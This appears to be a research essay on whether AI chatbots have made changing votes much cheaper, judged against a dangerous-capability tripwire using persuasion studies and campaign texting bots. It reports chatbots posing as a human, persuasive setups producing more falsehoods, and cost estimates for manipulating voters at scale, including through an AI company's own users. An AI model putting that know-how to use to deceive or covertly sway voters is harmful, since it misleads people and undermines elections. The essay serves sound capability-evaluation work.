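Cost per vote is hard to interpret when the effect is tiny, because an ordinary margin of error can then include zero and negative effects. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact persuades about 1 voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is 1 in 175. At a hypothetical $1 per contact, a changed vote costs $800 on the best guess and $175 on the optimistic estimate. If the true effect is zero, no amount of money changes a vote, so the cost per vote has no finite value. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the effect is negative and the campaign loses a vote for every $345 it spends.

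At $50.50 per vote, the invented chatbot would be 16 times as cost-effective as the best guess but only three and a half times as cost-effective as the optimistic estimate. Whether it crosses a tenfold threshold would depend on how cost-effective leaflets and phone calls are, which the AI part of the experiment could not determine.

Votes changed per $1,000 is a less intuitive measure than cost per vote changed, but it is more stable, and it is zero when the effect is zero. Karnofsky's own definition, effect per dollar, has the same form. At $1 per contact, $1,000 changes about 1.3 votes, with a range from −2.9 to 5.5. The same amount spent on the chatbot changes about 20, so the chatbot's advantage is between 14 and 23 votes per $1,000. Testers would do better to report this difference alongside any claim that AI is so many times cheaper.

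The test could also use a ballot measure, as Karnofsky's sketch allows. Kalla and Broockman's average effect for ballot measures is well above zero, and at $1 per contact it works out to about $31 per vote, with a range of roughly $20 to $69. But a model that changes votes cheaply on an unfamiliar ballot question may still have no effect on party loyalty.

### Planned votes and cast votes

Karnofsky's test relies on what volunteers report, and because ballots are secret, researchers can't check how an individual voted. They can measure actual votes by randomly assigning whole precincts and comparing the official counts. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of −0.02 points where campaigns had done this, so the near-zero result does not come from faulty surveys.

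The timing of the survey may matter more. In late August 2016, canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. When researchers surveyed the same voters again closer to the election, the effect had disappeared, and the same canvassing done near election day had no effect, even at first. An AI company that tested a model well before an election and surveyed voters right afterwards might record a low cost per vote that no campaign could match in October.

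Testing in the final weeks of a real race would fix this, but the company would then be interfering in the election it wanted to protect, and American universities cannot legally intervene in candidate elections. Follow-up surveys some weeks later are a reasonable compromise. Hiding the survey's purpose also helps, because people are then less likely to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Working America did this by mixing its political questions in with dozens of others.

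Chen and colleagues found a lasting 5-point effect on support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and they counted each new supporter as a vote. This measure is even further from an actual vote, because someone can change their mind about tuition and still vote for the same candidate.

### People who can walk away

Paid volunteers finish the conversation because it is their job, but voters can close the window. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a chat with their bot, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 of them, less than 1 percent, made at least two statements. The cost per conversation also depends on who counts as "reached". It was $2.64 counting everyone who typed at least one statement, and about $3.67 counting only those who typed at least two.

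Exposure cost accounts for the difficulty of getting people to start talking, but not for how they behave afterwards. The transcripts suggested that the paid survey participants engaged more willingly than people who came through Meta. The team nevertheless assumed that the chatbot would keep 100 percent of its survey effect in the real world and that the advert would keep 1 percent. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot. If the chatbot lost half its effect outside the survey, its cost per vote changed would double to between $96 and $148, and its advantage over the advert would almost disappear.

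### The price of the next vote

The average cost doesn't show how many votes can be changed at that price. Prolific, the website that supplied the paid participants, has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would change an estimated 5,500 votes, the most that could be changed through the site. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would change 21,000 votes by the team's figures.

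Campaigns presumably start with the votes that are cheapest to change. Suppose a chatbot changes 5,000 votes at $50 each and the next 5,000 at $150 each. The average cost is $100, but each additional vote would cost at least $150. The first 5,000 votes may be enough in a local race. For a national race, a tester should report the cost at several campaign sizes, because a small pilot measures only the cheapest votes.

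Measurements of traditional methods have a related problem. Most of the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected measure the effect of one more contact, not of a whole campaign. Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect could add up to one that matters.

### How large is "dramatic"?

Even a perfect measurement would need a threshold to compare it with. Karnofsky treated the numbers behind terms like "dramatically" as examples, which each company or government could adjust to its own goals and tolerance for risk. That flexibility makes sense in a sketch, but one developer could regard halving the cost per vote changed as dramatic while another required a hundredfold fall.

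Changing only the discount for the YouTube advert moved the traditional baseline from $100 to $7, a factor of 14, so a twofold improvement would be well within the error. The threshold has to be larger than the uncertainty in the baseline, or testers have to narrow that uncertainty first. Developers should also set the threshold, the baseline and the date of the follow-up survey before they run the test. A company that chooses them afterwards can nearly always find a reasonable-looking combination that keeps its model below the threshold.

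## Whether AI has made persuasion much cheaper

AI has probably not cut the cost of changing a vote tenfold for an ordinary campaign, and the evidence that it has even halved that cost is weak. This can be so even though recent models are clearly more persuasive in conversation than the people campaigns employ, because finding people who are willing to talk costs far more than running the conversation.

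### Chatbots and campaign adverts

Chen and colleagues came closest to running Karnofsky's test. They cite his tripwires and thank him. They estimate that the chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 per vote for a video advert, which makes the chatbot 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective.

The effects behind those prices come from two experiments with paid participants. In December 2024, 5,198 people chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 15.5 percentage points, and the video raised it by 15.7. When 3,412 people answered again five weeks later, the effects were 6.9 and 7.0 points. The cost estimate uses 13 points for the initial effect and 5 for the later one, close to the averages for three immigration questions.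 With the tuition figures, both methods would look about a quarter cheaper, but their ratio would hardly change. In about half of the chats, the model posed as a human teacher named Nicole, which made no detectable difference.

Because most campaign adverts are much shorter than three minutes, the team ran a second experiment in March 2025. Its 5,267 participants saw a real advert of 30 to 60 seconds, talked to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or did neither. The chatbot did slightly better than the advert on tuition (20.3 points against 19.1) and on opposing a higher minimum wage (12.5 against 9.7), but worse on transgender people's use of restrooms (6.0 against 9.8). Across all three subjects, the two were almost equally persuasive.

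So the chatbot was no more persuasive than the advert, and it comes out cheaper because the team adjusted the advert's survey effect steeply downward.

The chatbot was also hard to use on a large scale. A campaign that showed the team's Meta advert to 130 million American adults could expect 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed votes, about one for every 2,300 people who saw it. Even these figures may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to most other organisations. In their 2026 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but that this could change as models improved and more people used them.

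Three members of the team have since tested newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants and models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On tuition, the chatbots changed opinions by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots changed opinions by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advert. The advert's figure comes from the earlier paper, adjusted to match the new participants, because a technical fault blanked out the advert in this experiment.

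They concluded that the new models had surpassed campaign adverts, and attributed this to recent gains in general capability. But the chatbots had hardly improved. Their effect on tuition was 20.3 points in both papers, and on the minimum wage it rose only from 12.5 to 13.6. The gap opened mainly because the human side's effect fell from 19.1 to 13.5 points on tuition and, after the adjustment, from 9.7 to 5.9 on the minimum wage. This comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it gives little reason to think that smarter models are much better at changing minds. The experiment measured opinions only right after the conversation.

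### AI and professional persuaders

Canvassers, unlike adverts, can respond to what people say. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In total, 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

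The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each group of humans shifted agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and how many more points AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary paid participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
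| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the subjects, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

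AI won mainly by writing more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

These results can't be used directly in the formula for cost per vote, because they measure how strongly people agree, not how many changed sides. A whole group could move 13 points without anyone switching. Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This seriously limits any attempt to reshape public opinion, but it matters less to a campaign that persuades voters in the last few weeks before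 an election.

### Donations and petitions

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise real money for the charity. Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. Four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

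A donation is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it costs the giver money, whereas someone can tell a researcher that a chatbot was convincing just to be agreeable. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 14,779 British adults. In the larger of its two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Surveys of opinion may therefore also be a poor guide to which methods make people act.

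Neither result is quite the same as changing someone's vote. In the petition experiments, AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures it won came mostly from people who already supported it. This is more like getting supporters to vote than winning over opponents. Giving up a £1 bonus is also much easier than giving up a political loyalty.

Hackenburg and colleagues give no cost per donation, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages, not counting any time spent waiting for a partner. The participant earned about £2 for the same ten minutes. If computing cost a few pence per conversation, each extra pound donated cost about £380 with canvassers and £10 with AI.

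On these figures AI is almost forty times as cost-effective, which would easily count as dramatic. But both methods lost money, and Karnofsky's test compares AI with the best traditional method. Paying people £140 an hour to message strangers is unusually expensive, and campaigns don't normally do it. The calculation shows how cheaply AI can replace a person in a text conversation, but not how AI compares with a well-run advertising campaign.

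### Votes for candidates

Most of these experiments concern policies, and people's views on policies are often easier to change than their views on parties. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models instead argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

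The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, who chatted for about six minutes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Lin and colleagues found meaningful shifts in all three countries, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

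This is the best evidence that AI can affect the choice between candidates. Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaign contact has almost no effect on that choice. The result is still difficult to turn into a price, because the 3.9 points measure a change in candidate preference, and a committed Trump voter who comes to like Harris slightly more will usually still vote for Trump. Lin and colleagues report larger effects than video adverts typically have, but their figures for adverts come from earlier experiments with other participants. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not hold in a real campaign. Knowing this could have made them more guarded, or more attentive than a voter would be.

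### How much more persuasive AI could become

The largest study of what makes AI persuasive is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Size mattered less, since Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points. A hundredfold increase would therefore add only about 3.

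In *Levers*, the most effective instruction was to give as much information as possible. The paper has no comparison with a real campaign, but this finding is consistent with the later contest with the debaters, in which unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. But Chen and colleagues found that the instruction made no difference on average across their four models, and that it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. In the petition experiments, it was the least effective of eight strategies at winning signatures.

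Models that gave more information also made more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both *Levers* and the election experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A model that has to keep producing claims presumably runs out of accurate ones. In the contest with the debaters, participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many false claims that partner had made. This matters for the review that Karnofsky proposed, which would examine whether a model persuades with true information, because a developer might find that the most cost-effective version of its model is also the least truthful.

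### AI in real campaigns

American campaigns were using conversational AI before the November 2026 midterm elections. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that imitate candidates, hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants. One supplier, Convos, sends mass texts for campaigns, hoping people will reply. Its co-founder Tom Carroll told KSL that recipients can text questions back to the number at any time during the campaign (*Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*).

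There seems to be no published field trial showing how many votes these bots change. A campaign could run one without much difficulty by randomly assigning phone numbers to get an AI conversation, an ordinary text or nothing, and then surveying all three groups.

Texting could make exposure much cheaper, but it may make the AI less persuasive. People expect text messages to be short, and AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on long replies. The slowed-down version, which wrote about 55 words at a time, was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one. A bot that writes texts of ordinary length might therefore lose about a third of its effect.

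### Whether AI has crossed the tripwire

Whether AI has made persuasion much cheaper depends mostly on how well adverts work outside surveys. In the 2026 paper, chatbots were 1.5 times as persuasive as the human video on tuition and 2.3 times as persuasive as the advert on the minimum wage. The table applies these ratios to the 2025 cost estimates, assuming that the effects of both methods fade at the same rate and that conversations still cost the same. A figure above 1 means the chatbot changes more votes per dollar than the advert.

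| Share of its survey effect that an advert keeps | Chatbot relative to advert, 2025 effects | Chatbot relative to advert, 2026 effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (lowest expert guess) | 1.4 to 2.1 | 2.0 to 4.8 |
| 5 percent | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| 14 percent (median expert guess) | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.34 |

If "dramatic" means twofold, AI may have reached the threshold, but only if the lowest guess among twelve experts is about right. Even on the figures most favourable to the chatbot, its advantage falls below twofold once the advert keeps more than about 2.4 percent of its survey effect. If "dramatic" means tenfold, AI has not reached the threshold in any row of the table.

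The table concerns opinions on policy. In a presidential race, adverts might have almost no effect, and even a small lasting effect from a chatbot would then be large by comparison. If one conversation in a hundred changed a vote for president, each changed vote would cost $239 to $368 at the prices Chen and colleagues paid. That might well be less than campaigns pay per changed vote now, but nobody has shown that conversations change votes at that rate.

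Reaching voters is a bigger obstacle than persuasive power. At 2025 prices, cutting the cost per vote from $100 to $10 would require a single conversation to have a lasting effect of 24 to 37 points, while the cost estimate assumes 5. The largest gain from training that *Levers* found, 51 percent, would raise those 5 points to only about 7.5. A campaign could reach $10 without any gain in persuasive power if each conversation cost 50 cents in total, compared with the $2.39 to $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid.

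Mass texting might make persuasion much cheaper. Suppose each text costs 3 cents (an invented price) and one recipient in ten has a real conversation with the bot. Finding each person willing to talk then costs 30 cents, computing adds 5 cents, and each vote gained costs $7. If only one recipient in a hundred talks to the bot, each vote costs $61. The reply rate therefore matters more than any plausible improvement in the model's arguments. The people who reply may also mostly be supporters already.

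If an AI company could bring up politics in its own users' conversations and get the same 5-point effect, it would pay only for computing, about $1 per vote. That is a hundredth of the advert's cost per vote on the lowest expert guess, and about a seventh on the median. Users who came for help with a spreadsheet might be much less receptive than paid participants, and many would object if they noticed. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind persuasive models could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access.
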